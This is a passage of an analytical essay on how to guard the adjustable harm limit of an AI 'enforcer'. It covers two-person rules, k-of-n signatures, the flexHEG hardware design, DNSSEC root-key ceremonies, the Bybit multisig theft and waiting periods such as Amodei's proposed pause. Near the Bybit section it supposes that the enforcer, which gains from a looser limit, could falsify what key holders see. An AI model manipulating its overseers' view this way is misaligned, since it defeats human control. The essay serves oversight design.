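Each pair of keys produces one "vote" to launch. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough, so all six officers in the other three crews could refuse without preventing the launch. Wiese explains in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* that the voting system is designed to stop a single crew from launching on its own and to let several launch centers override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

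Officers have some room to object. They must refuse an illegal order, and Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president unexpectedly asked for a strike, he would first want to know why. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. These objections could delay a strike, but during an incoming attack the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, which leaves little time for objections.

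Under what nuclear planners call the "always/never rule", a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. But each added safeguard could also block a legitimate order. The missile force therefore requires two keys within each crew to prevent unauthorized use, but needs only two of five crews to launch, so that a legitimate order can still be carried out if some crews fail to act. If each crew independently failed to turn its keys one time in ten, at least two of the five would still turn them about 99.95% of the time.

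An enforcer's lock would face the same conflict. But the nuclear rule mainly restrains subordinates, whereas the overseers need to fear a loosening they order themselves, properly and in writing, in the week after an attack. If they copied the launch system, two technicians would have to turn their keys together to lower q, and both would have a duty to do it when told. So a second person has to consent to the decision as well as to carrying it out.

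NATO has an arrangement that comes closer to this. Allied aircraft are assigned to deliver some American nuclear weapons, but an American unit keeps custody of the weapons. Under the Department of Defense's safety manual, that unit hands a weapon over only after a valid order has arrived through both the NATO and the American channels. The manual allows people to depart from many safety rules in an emergency, but not from this one. Either country can therefore prevent such a strike, the ally by withholding its aircraft or the United States by withholding the weapon.

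### When the second person copies the first

Suppose each of two people would wrongly approve a bad request with probability 0.1. If they judge independently, both approve it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose that half the time the second person simply repeats the first one's answer. After a wrong approval by the first, the second is certain to go along in the half of cases where they copy, and goes along with probability 0.1 in the rest. The chance that both approve is then

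0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055.

If each person errs with probability p, and the second copies the first in a fraction r of cases and judges independently in the rest, both err with probability p × (r + (1 − r)p).

| Share of decisions copied (r) | Both approve, if each errs 1 time in 10 | Both approve, if each errs 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.0011 |
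| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.0051 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Copying does more damage when the people are careful. When p is 0.01, copying one decision in ten makes a joint mistake about eleven times as likely as it would be if both judged independently. If the second person copies half the time, the pair's error rate is always at least half that of one person alone. Adding people is a poor remedy, because five people do only about as well as two independent judges if four of the five each copy the first person half the time.

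Most of the measured evidence on two-person rules comes from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check a drug before the first one gives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded whether each check was independent or "primed", meaning that the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second.

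Patient Safety Learning (2020), a British charity, summarized the study's results. Most nurses carried out the double-checks that the hospital required, but seldom independently, and checks that weren't independent made little difference to the frequency or severity of errors. When nurses double-checked without being required to, errors were fewer and less serious. People may check better when they choose to, or nurses who volunteer for an extra check may simply be more careful. Because the study was observational, it can't show that making checks voluntary would help.

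A second nurse may miss a mistake even when checking the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, but they caught none. In 14 of these cases, they checked the step that was wrong and passed it.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a 29% reduction that the researchers doubted was clinically important. In the formula above, this corresponds to a second nurse who copies the first about 71% of the time. That reading is crude, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot, but it is far from independence. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration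 errors* found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. In the studies it covered, nurses' compliance with double-checking ranged from 52% to 97%.

*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomized trial in a simulated ward, found that independent double-checking helped experienced nurses detect errors but did not help nurses early in their careers. It also took about five minutes longer for each set of medications. The trial's conclusions include a warning about social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the job. The result for early-career nurses suggests that an enforcer should not give the second approval to an official who doesn't understand what q does, because that person would meet the letter of the rule but add almost nothing.

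The hospital evidence applies only in part. Nurses check drugs all day, often with interruptions, whereas overseers might consider a loosening a few times a year and could spend a week on it. But a nurse can compare the syringe with a prescription, and a missile technician can compare a colleague's work with a manual. Approvers of a loosening would have no correct value of q to compare the request with, so they would be judging its merits, and people rely more on each other's judgment for questions like that. A test written in advance, like the forecast of attack rates described earlier, would give them something firmer to check against.

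### Shared pressure and shared temptation

Two people can also make the same mistake without ever speaking, because the same event has frightened them both. Suppose that one request in ten comes during a crisis, when each approver would wrongly approve with probability 0.55, and that at other times the figure is 0.05. On average each still errs one time in ten. But the chance that both err is

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325,

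which is more than three times the figure for independent judges. About 93% of these joint mistakes happen during a crisis. Putting the approvers in separate rooms would not help, since the source of the error is outside both rooms. This is the main reason to want one approver from another country or institution.

The rule can fail in a third way if both people want the same wrong thing. Companies and governments often require two signatures to prevent corruption, a practice known as the four-eyes principle. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested this principle in a laboratory bribery game, applying it to the side offering the bribe. The rule had no effect when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. An earlier experiment, *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), found that the rule increased corrupt behavior.

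One possible explanation is that the second person may become an accomplice. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten compares three experiments and points out that partners could talk to each other in the two where the rule increased corruption. Three small experiments that differ in several ways can't settle whether communication was the cause. Overseers who loosen a limit also aren't taking bribes, and most will believe they are protecting the public. But two frightened officials could easily reassure each other in much the same way, so it would be sensible to have each record a decision before they confer.

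### One to tighten, two to loosen

AI developers already use two-party approval, mainly to protect model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including weights, requires approval from more than one party. The security measures Anthropic announced in May 2025 included two-party authorization for access to weights.

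These rules resemble the nuclear one and have the same gap. They make it harder for a single employee, or a hacker with that employee's password, to steal a model, but they do little to restrain the company's leadership, because the approvers work for the same managers. Lowering q on a running enforcer doesn't involve copying its weights, so a rule limited to access to weights might not apply. A two-person rule for an enforcer would have to cover the right to change its settings.

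The American safety manual contains a good precedent for treating loosening and tightening differently. Each military service may impose restrictions stricter than the approved safety rules, but no service may change those rules on its own. Applied to an enforcer, the principle could look like this:

| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Stop the enforcer, or set a limit stricter than the baseline | Any one overseer |
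| Cancel a loosening and return to the baseline limit | Any one overseer |
| Restart the enforcer, or return from a stricter setting to the baseline | Any one overseer, after a day |
| Loosen the limit beyond the baseline | One approver from each of two separate chains of command |

The last row covers every way of loosening the limit, not only lowering q. The one-day delay in the third row prevents a hurried colleague from undoing a stop minutes after someone orders it.

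The number of people who hold the power to stop the enforcer also matters. If ten people hold it, and each has a 1% chance per year of misusing it through error, blackmail or bribery, there is nearly a 10% chance every year that someone will wrongly switch the enforcer off. A few holders would therefore be better than many. The overseers could also require a second person's agreement if the same holder orders another stop within, say, a month.

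Two approvers have separate chains of command only if no single person can dismiss them both or cut both their budgets. This is hard to arrange because, although officials in the defense and justice ministries have different bosses, in many countries both bosses answer to the same president or prime minister, who can replace either of them. Like Lohmann's central banker, an approver who expects to be replaced may give in without resisting. One approver could instead come from a court, an independent agency with protected terms of office or, as in the NATO arrangement, another government, though an ally that suffered in the same attack might be just as frightened.

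The approvers' sources of advice need to be separate too. If both approvers ask the same AI model whether a loosening is safe, or both rely on the enforcer's account of why it failed, a single error can mislead both, even if they are honest. The Air Force applies a similar principle to safety reviews. An organization that performs an independent analysis of a weapon system can't be directly responsible for designing, maintaining or operating it. For an enforcer, each approver would need their own technical staff, and at least one of those teams should do its analysis without the model that the other uses.

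The overseer who wants to loosen the limit would write down the exact new settings, the reasons and the evidence. Each approver would receive this separately, work out how far the ceiling on harm would rise and record a decision before seeing the other's. The software would apply the change only if both had approved identical text, since otherwise one might approve a move from q = 0.1 to q = 0.05 while the other approves a later draft that says 0.01. If an audit finds an account that could have changed the limit alone, the overseers should treat it as a breach even if nobody used it, just as the Air Force counts opportunity as a violation.

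Requiring two approvals will also block some good requests. If each approver wrongly refuses a justified request to loosen a limit one time in ten, and they judge independently, at least one of them will refuse 19% of the time. Accepting any two approvals from a pool of five, as the missile force does, would block fewer good requests but let through more bad ones. If the overseers can go to all five, and each wrongly approves a bad request one time in ten, the chance that at least two will approve it is about 8%, compared with 1% for a fixed pair. A missile force can accept this arrangement because its crews check whether an order is genuine, and a valid code leaves little room for opinion. For judgments about an enforcer's limit, it would be safer to name the two approvers in advance, with a substitute for each in case of illness.

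The overseers could measure how well the pair works by mixing deliberately flawed requests in with real ones and counting how many get through. If each approver passes about 10 flawed requests in 100 and both pass the same one only once, they are probably judging independently. If they pass five or six of the same ones, the second approver is copying the first about half the time, or both tend to miss the same kinds of flaws. But such trials would mostly take place in quiet months, so the overseers would learn little about how the same two people would judge a request in the week after an attack.

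## Splitting control of the limit among several key holders

A rule that two officials must approve any change to q depends on an administrator's good behavior if that administrator can change q alone in the enforcer's settings. Cryptography can remove this dependence by having the machine that runs the enforcer reject any new setting that lacks enough valid approvals, no matter who enters it. The same method lets the overseers divide the power to approve among five or seven people in different countries.

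### What the device checks

The basic tool is the digital signature. A key holder keeps a private key, which is a large secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The holder uses the private key to turn a message into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. Changing one character of the message makes the check fail, and no one knows a practical way to forge a signature without the private key.

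The device running the enforcer would store the public keys of, say, five holders. An overseer who wants to lower q from 0.1 to 0.05 writes a file with the new setting and sends it to the holders, and those who agree sign it. The device installs the file if it has valid signatures from at least k different holders, and otherwise keeps the old setting. This is called a quorum, or k-of-n, rule.

A signature doesn't expire by itself, so an overseer could save a file that the holders approved in last year's crisis and install it again this year. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common defense called rollback protection. Each file carries a version number, and the device accepts only files with a higher number than the one in its secure memory.

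The signed file also has to cover the base distribution and the program that reads q, since protecting q is useless if somebody can replace that program.

### Dividing one key, or counting several

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. A dealer picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line 7 + 5x. The first holder gets the value at x = 1, which is 12. The second gets the value at x = 2, which is 17 and reduces to 0. The third gets the value at x = 3, which is 22 and reduces to 5.

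Now the first and third holders combine their shares. The line goes from 12 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. Since x rises by 2, the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which is 12 − 5 = 7.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the line passes through 12 at x = 1, but every secret from 0 to 16 has exactly one slope that fits. A secret of 3 would give a slope of 9, for example, and a secret of 11 would give a slope of 1. Real systems replace 17 with a very large prime, which makes guessing the secret impractical. To require three shares, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds need curves with more terms.

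The weakness of secret sharing is that somebody has to reassemble the secret to use it. The computer that does this briefly holds the whole key, and anyone who copies the key from that computer no longer needs the holders. Replacing a holder is awkward too. The dealer can draw a new line through the same secret and hand out new shares, but any two people who kept their old shares can still recover the secret.

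With multiple signatures (multisig), each holder has their own complete key and the device counts the signatures. There is no single secret to steal, and the signatures show who approved. However, the device must store the list of holders and the rule for counting their signatures.

With threshold signatures, each holder has a share of one signing key and uses it to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into one ordinary signature without anyone reassembling the key, so the device needs only one public key to check it. But the signature usually looks the same whichever holders took part, so an outsider can't tell who approved.

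Requiring multiple signatures seems the best choice for an enforcer, because the people who approve a loosening should be identifiable and accountable for it. Storing five public keys is easy. Secret sharing makes more sense for backing up a rarely needed key.

### The flexHEG approval rules

The most detailed published design for such a check on AI hardware is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, described in three April 2025 reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would have a guarantee processor, which outsiders could audit, to check whether the chip's use follows a set of rules. A secure enclosure around it would show signs of tampering or, in a stronger version, permanently disable the chip when someone tried to break in. The main purpose is to let AI developers and governments prove to each other what they are doing with their chips. If an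 enforcer ran on such chips, the rules could include its optimization limit.

Petrie and Aarne give the approval check in pseudocode. The processor first computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the update. It then goes through the signatures one by one, skipping any from someone who isn't on the list of approvers. It also skips any from an approver it has already counted, so that a single holder can't supply all k required signatures. It tests each remaining signature against that approver's public key and accepts the update once it finds k valid ones.

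They also suggest different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a parameter within a set range might take a smaller majority. With five key holders, an enforcer's version could look like this:

| Change | Signatures needed |
|---|---|
| Any setting at the baseline limit or stricter | None from the key holders |
| Lowering q below the baseline, down to a fixed minimum | 3 of 5 |
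| New program code or a new base distribution | 4 of 5 |
| Changing the list of key holders or the thresholds | 4 of 5 |
| Lowering q below the fixed minimum | Not possible |

The last row needs a part of the program that no update can modify. That part should be very short because any security flaw in it would be permanent, as Petrie and Aarne warn about restrictions of this kind.

The threshold for changing the list of key holders protects all the other thresholds. In the flexHEG design, an update can change who approves later updates and how many signatures they need. Suppose there are five holders, and new code takes four signatures but a new list takes only three. Three holders who want new code can't approve it directly, but they can replace the two who disagree and then approve it with all five signatures. The threshold for changing the list must therefore be at least as high as any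 other. Requiring all five signatures would go too far, because if one holder lost a key, the others could never replace it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss who should hold the keys if states use such chips to enforce an agreement. In their basic version, each of a few major powers must sign every change, so each has a veto. Smaller states could share one approval as a bloc. Alternatively, changes could require a supermajority vote, perhaps giving some states more votes than others.

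They expect the major powers to resist a supermajority rule unless each has enough votes to block a change alone. Otherwise the others could, for example, vote to slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. If a change needs k of n votes to pass, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, which is three when the threshold is five of seven. They give the number as n − k, but withholding that many leaves exactly k votes, so the change still passes.

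A veto's effect depends on whether the proposed change tightens or loosens a limit. Aarne and Petrie, who are mostly concerned with new restrictions, point out that when everyone must agree to one, the state with the highest tolerance for risk decides. If everyone must instead agree to loosen an enforcer's limit, the most cautious state decides. Aarne and Petrie also consider a rule that would allow restrictions only to become more permissive. It would protect chip owners from abuse, though they think it unsuitable in many cases. Applied to an enforcer, the rule would allow its limits to be loosened but never tightened again.

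A state that withholds its approval also has less power over an enforcer than over FlexHEG chips. FlexHEG rules expire, and the chips may lock down if the approvers can't agree on new ones, so a single state could use the threat of a lockdown to extract concessions unless the design included a fallback. If a state refuses to loosen an enforcer's limit, the baseline stays in force. In an emergency, though, a government with a veto could demand almost anything for its signature, and it might even be the attacker. Requiring four of five signatures is therefore safer than requiring all five.

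As of April 2025, flexHEG was a design with a roadmap. Petrie and Aarne mentioned one prototype, which measured a chip's power use from outside. They estimated that a working version for leading AI chips would cost between $10 million and $100 million, and wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027. Adapting existing tamper-evident technology would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing an open-source guarantee processor another 10 to 40. If chip makers built the system directly into new chips, chips without it would drop out of frontier AI development roughly four to eight years after that work began.

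Checking signatures is easy. Phones and other consumer devices already refuse software without the manufacturer's signature, and requiring several signatures adds a few lines of code. Protecting the chip from an owner with physical access to it is much harder. Petrie and Aarne mention that people have reportedly defeated some of the seals that inspectors use under nuclear treaties. An enforcer's overseers would have that access too, because they would own the building, so such a lock needs guards or inspectors who don't work for them.

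### How many signatures to require

A higher threshold makes it harder to get a bad loosening approved, but also harder to assemble a quorum for a good one. Suppose that someone seeking a harmful loosening can win over each of five holders with probability 0.1, and that the overseers can reach each holder in time with probability 0.9. If the holders are independent of each other, the chance that at least three of them approve the harmful loosening is

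10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five holders are won over. The chance of reaching fewer than three holders is the same, because each is unreachable with probability 0.1. The table gives the results for other thresholds.

| Signatures required (k) | Wrongful approval | Failure to reach a quorum |
|---|---|---|
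| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best row depends on how bad each mistake is. If harmful and justified requests are equally common, going from three signatures to four stops about 0.8% of the harmful ones and blocks about 7.3% of the justified ones. That is worthwhile if granting a harmful request does more than nine times as much damage as blocking a justified one. Going from four to five is worthwhile only if it does more than 729 times as much. For a change that could end in catastrophe, four looks better than three, as long as the enforcer can work reasonably well at the baseline while the overseers look for the missing holder.

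The holders must be reachable and must also agree to the request. If each one refuses a justified request one time in ten, the chance that a given holder both answers and signs falls from 0.9 to 0.81. A three-of-five quorum then fails about 5% of the time and a five-of-five quorum about 65% of the time.

All these figures assume that the key holders make mistakes independently, which would probably be wrong after an attack. In the earlier crisis figures, each person wrongly approves with probability 0.55 for one request in ten and 0.05 for the rest. With those figures, wrongful approval rises from 0.86% to 6% under three-of-five, and from 0.001% to 0.5% under five-of-five, about 500 times as much. Requiring more signatures still helps, but far less than in the table.

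Holders can also become unreachable at the same time. If some event cuts off all five on one day in a hundred, the failure rate is at least 1%, whatever the threshold is.

### The internet's root key

The longest public record of a k-of-n lock comes from the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers check whether an answer is authentic. The chain of signatures leads back to one private key, the root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), run by an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps this key in secure hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, people meet at one of the sites for a ceremony where they use the root key to sign other keys.

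IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware. The officers must come from separate organizations and have no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Seven other people hold shares of a backup key, and five shares are enough to recover it. The policy sets the PIN on every officer's smartcard to 11223344, so the security must come from the cards, the safes and the people watching.

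With the probabilities from the table, a three-of-seven rule would give a 2.6% chance of wrongful approval and a 0.02% chance of failing to reach a quorum. A five-of-seven rule would give a 0.02% chance of wrongful approval and a 2.6% chance of failing to reach a quorum. The three-of-seven rule suits the ceremonies because they have to happen every few months. The five-of-seven rule suits recovery, which should almost never happen and would be valuable to a thief.

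In the presentation *Root KSK Management in 2020*, IANA executive Kim Davies (2020) reports that during ten years of ceremonies, staff had fixed every problem the same day. Then, in early 2020, a jammed safe delayed one ceremony and the pandemic threatened the next.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key ceremony, a safe failed to open while staff were replacing its lock. The lock registered the right combination, but the bolt didn't move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, which triggered the safe's anti-burglary defenses. The staff worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late, and IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) told users that DNSSEC would continue without interruption. None of the seven officers was at fault, but they all depended on the same safe, and a quorum calculation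 that counts only officers doesn't include that risk.

The pandemic was more serious because officers could no longer count on flying to the United States for the next ceremony, due on 23 April. Two days before that date, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reported the ICANN board's warning that parts of the internet could stop working in July if no ceremony took place. The staff considered drilling open the officers' deposit boxes and, as a last resort, leaving the root zone unsigned. Davies wrote that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion becomes "your worst enemy" when recovering from such an event.

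Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four ICANN staff members in the Los Angeles area, who used them while the officers watched by video and could object. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people were to be in the room. They would produce nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. The operator kept the extra signatures to release in three-month batches.

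The ceremony succeeded, but for a while employees of one organization and its affiliate held four credentials, one more than a quorum. The hardware couldn't detect this because it counts cards without identifying who holds them. When the staff first raised the idea on a mailing list, Sergey Myasoedov replied that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system. That doesn't seem to have happened. The operators had announced their plan publicly, streamed the ceremony and obtained the board's approval. But to keep the system running, they gave up for one ceremony the separation that the quorum was meant to guarantee.

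Key holders for an enforcer would face the same temptation if they couldn't travel or their equipment failed, and the overseers would be the obvious people to offer to hold their keys. A rule against lending keys would need to name substitutes from outside the overseers' organization and define what counts as an emergency. Davies admits that the root-key operators had planned for a ceremony without enough officers, but hadn't clearly defined when the plan would apply.

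Davies explains that the design mainly guards against undetected access, because staff who detect a break-in can replace the root key. An enforcer might lack that remedy. Scheduled replacement is slow. IANA's calendar, *Root KSK Ceremonies*, shows that the current key was created in April 2024, and the switch to it took place on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch went as planned, though ICANN was looking into reports that some systems had been affected. The old key stays valid until January 2027. An enforcer with a wrongly loosened limit could do its damage long before anyone finished replacing keys.

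The root key is good evidence that a k-of-n lock can run for many years, with holders on several continents, and survive a complete change of key. It is much weaker evidence that holders would resist pressure. A root-key officer follows a public script prepared well in advance and checks that everyone else follows it too. Nobody asks the officers whether signing the root zone is wise, and they are unlikely to be blamed for deaths if they refuse.

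The timing would differ as well. The policy requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which might be far too long after an attack. Holders of an enforcer's keys could sign from home, since multiple signatures don't require anyone to meet. Davies's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* raises the similar question of whether the root key should depend less on physical separation now that travel has proved so fragile. The drawback of signing from home is that each holder has to look after a key alone.

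### The cryptographers who lost a key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, held its leadership election with Helios, a voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were required to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could recover the tally. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement, which calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

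The association required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers evidently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key during an election. The count then fails 5.9% of the time under a three-of-three rule and 0.12% under two-of-three. But if each trustee has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that enough of them are corrupt is 0.1% under three-of-three and 2.8% under two-of-three.

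The association accepted that trade-off. Graham Turner, a technology reporter, writes that the association replaced the trustee, adopted a two-of-three threshold with written instructions for handling keys, and reran the vote from 21 November to 20 December. Schneier also notes the change of threshold in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

The mistake delayed the IACR by a month and caused it some embarrassment. If changing an enforcer's limit required signatures from all five key holders, one lost key would keep the enforcer at its baseline permanently. This failure is fairly safe because the limit doesn't loosen. But overseers who could never change the setting again would have a strong reason to build another system that the lock doesn't cover.

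Regular checks prevent losses from piling up unnoticed. IANA has each holder of a backup share prove once a year that they still have it. Suppose each of seven holders has a 2% chance per year of losing their share, and recovering the key takes five shares. If nobody checks for ten years, there is a 12% chance that three or more shares will be lost, making the key unrecoverable. Checking every year and replacing lost shares cuts the ten-year risk to about 0.3%. An enforcer's key holders could prove they still have their shares by signing a harmless test message every month, which would also show how quickly the overseers can reach them.

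### The Bybit theft

Splitting control does not help if every holder signs the wrong thing. On 21 February 2025, thieves working for North Korea took about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a cold wallet, one kept offline for safety, and moving it required several people's signatures. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the attackers targeted the web page where the signers reviewed each transfer rather than the signature scheme.

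That page came from an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's machine and altered the code. According to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, they probably made the change two days before the theft, and it affected only transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address. Other users had no reason to complain because their transactions worked normally.

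Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how Bybit's staff saw the right destination on the screen when they approved a routine transfer. The transaction they signed instead gave attackers control of the wallet. They could have caught the difference on the hardware devices that held their keys, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved without checking the full details there. Investigators later found altered code in the browser files of all three signers' computers.

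All the signatures were genuine, and the check worked as designed. Three signers gave little more protection than one because they were all looking at the same false page. If attackers can falsify what every holder sees for one request in a hundred, requiring all five holders to sign can't bring the rate of wrongful approval much below 1%, compared with the 0.001% shown in the table above.

The theft also shows why changes to the rules need more protection than ordinary changes. The signers thought they were moving some money, but the request they signed changed who controlled all of it. The equivalent for an enforcer would be a file that appears to lower q slightly but also replaces the list of key holders. A higher threshold for changing the list would help, because the device would read the real file and require a fourth signature, which the attackers might not have. It wouldn't help if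 the fourth holder saw the same false page.

Each holder should therefore read the request on equipment the others don't share. This check is easier for an enforcer than for a cryptocurrency wallet, because the enforcer's most important setting is a single number. A small screen on the signing device could show "q: 0.1 → 0.05" along with any change to the list of holders, and the holder could compare this with the written request before pressing the button. A new base distribution is much harder to show this way. The screen can display its fingerprint, which lets the holders confirm that they are all approving the same file, but not that the file is safe.

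Aarne and Petrie suggest a stronger form of separation for chips that rival countries have to trust. Each side builds its own security processor to the same specification, and the device locks down if the processors' outputs differ. Key holders could similarly view each request in two independently written programs and refuse to sign if the displays differ. This would cause some false alarms, and the holders would need the discipline to stop each time, including in the week after an attack.

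The enforcer, which may gain from a looser limit, should have no part in preparing what the holders see. A system able to stop skilled attackers could probably alter a web page as effectively as the people who robbed Bybit did. The holders would need computers the enforcer can't reach, which is awkward because its job includes watching for attacks on computers.

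## Waiting periods and automatic expiry

Bybit's wallet carried out the thieves' transaction as soon as it had enough signatures. A waiting period would have given the signers time to discover what they had approved. In a lock on an enforcer, a waiting period is a fixed delay between when a looser limit is approved and when the device applies it. Automatic expiry gives the looser limit an end date, after which the baseline limit returns unless the key holders renew the loosening.

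Automatic expiry directly counters the ratchet. Overseers who have loosened a limit seldom see a reason to tighten it again, but if the loosening has an end date, the baseline returns without any action from them. In the earlier example, ten halvings of q over some years raised the multiplier on expected harm from 10 to 10,240. If each halving had expired before the next failure, the multiplier would never have exceeded 20.

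### What a delay buys

A waiting period gives people time to calm down, which is the usual argument for one, but it can also improve a decision when nobody calms down. In the example based on Strotz's work, overseers who counted anything later at half its value weighed an immediate benefit of 4 against a later harm that they counted as 3, and they loosened the limit. If a loosening can't take effect for 60 days, they halve its benefit too, so they compare 2 with 3 and leave the limit alone.

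This works only if they vote at the start of the wait, because by the end the benefit is immediate again and they would compare 4 with 3. When the pressure comes from grief or public anger, the vote should come at the end instead, because those feelings are strongest at the start and a vote two months later would be calmer. A lock can deal with both problems by requiring a vote at the start and another at the end, and letting the request lapse if the second never happens. Similarly, Sweden's parliament has to pass the same text twice to amend the constitution, with a general election in between.

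The time between the votes is useful in itself. Investigators may revise their first account of an attack, and technical reviewers could replay the attack in a simulation to see whether the proposed setting would have stopped it. A partner government could object. A key holder who signed because of a false display could check the file on another machine and withdraw their signature. All of them would need the exact file on the first day of the wait, and any change to the file should restart the wait.

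Waiting also lets some attacks through. In the earlier forecast, each attempt had a 30% chance of success if attackers had outgrown the limit and a 10% chance if they hadn't. Suppose a looser limit would bring the 30% back down to 10%, attackers try once a month, and the overseers think it 50% likely that attackers have outgrown the limit. A 60-day wait then allows 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2 extra successful attacks on average, or one for every five waits. A 14-day wait allows about 0.05. The number could be higher, because attackers who know the length of the wait can hurry to repeat whatever worked. These extra attacks are the main reason to let someone waive the delay in a crisis, though a waiver that is easy to get would effectively remove the delay.

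### Amodei's wait before a model helps build the next

The most prominent proposal for a waiting period in AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggests a law that would bar companies for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve future models (Amodei, 2026). A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

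Amodei is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. In its full form, each model would build the next without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

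Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt (Parekh, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026), and Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

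Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 14 days is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of models lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. He also criticizes Amodei for holding off on the longer wait until competitors adopt it too.

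Amodei argues that a company loses its place in a race if it delays. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling that "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, the company chose a much shorter wait for itself than the one it recommended for everybody. Most of John's savers similarly picked the lowest penalty on offer. Overseers who set their own waiting period would probably make it short too.

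Forecasters have estimated how much time such waits would gain. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence.

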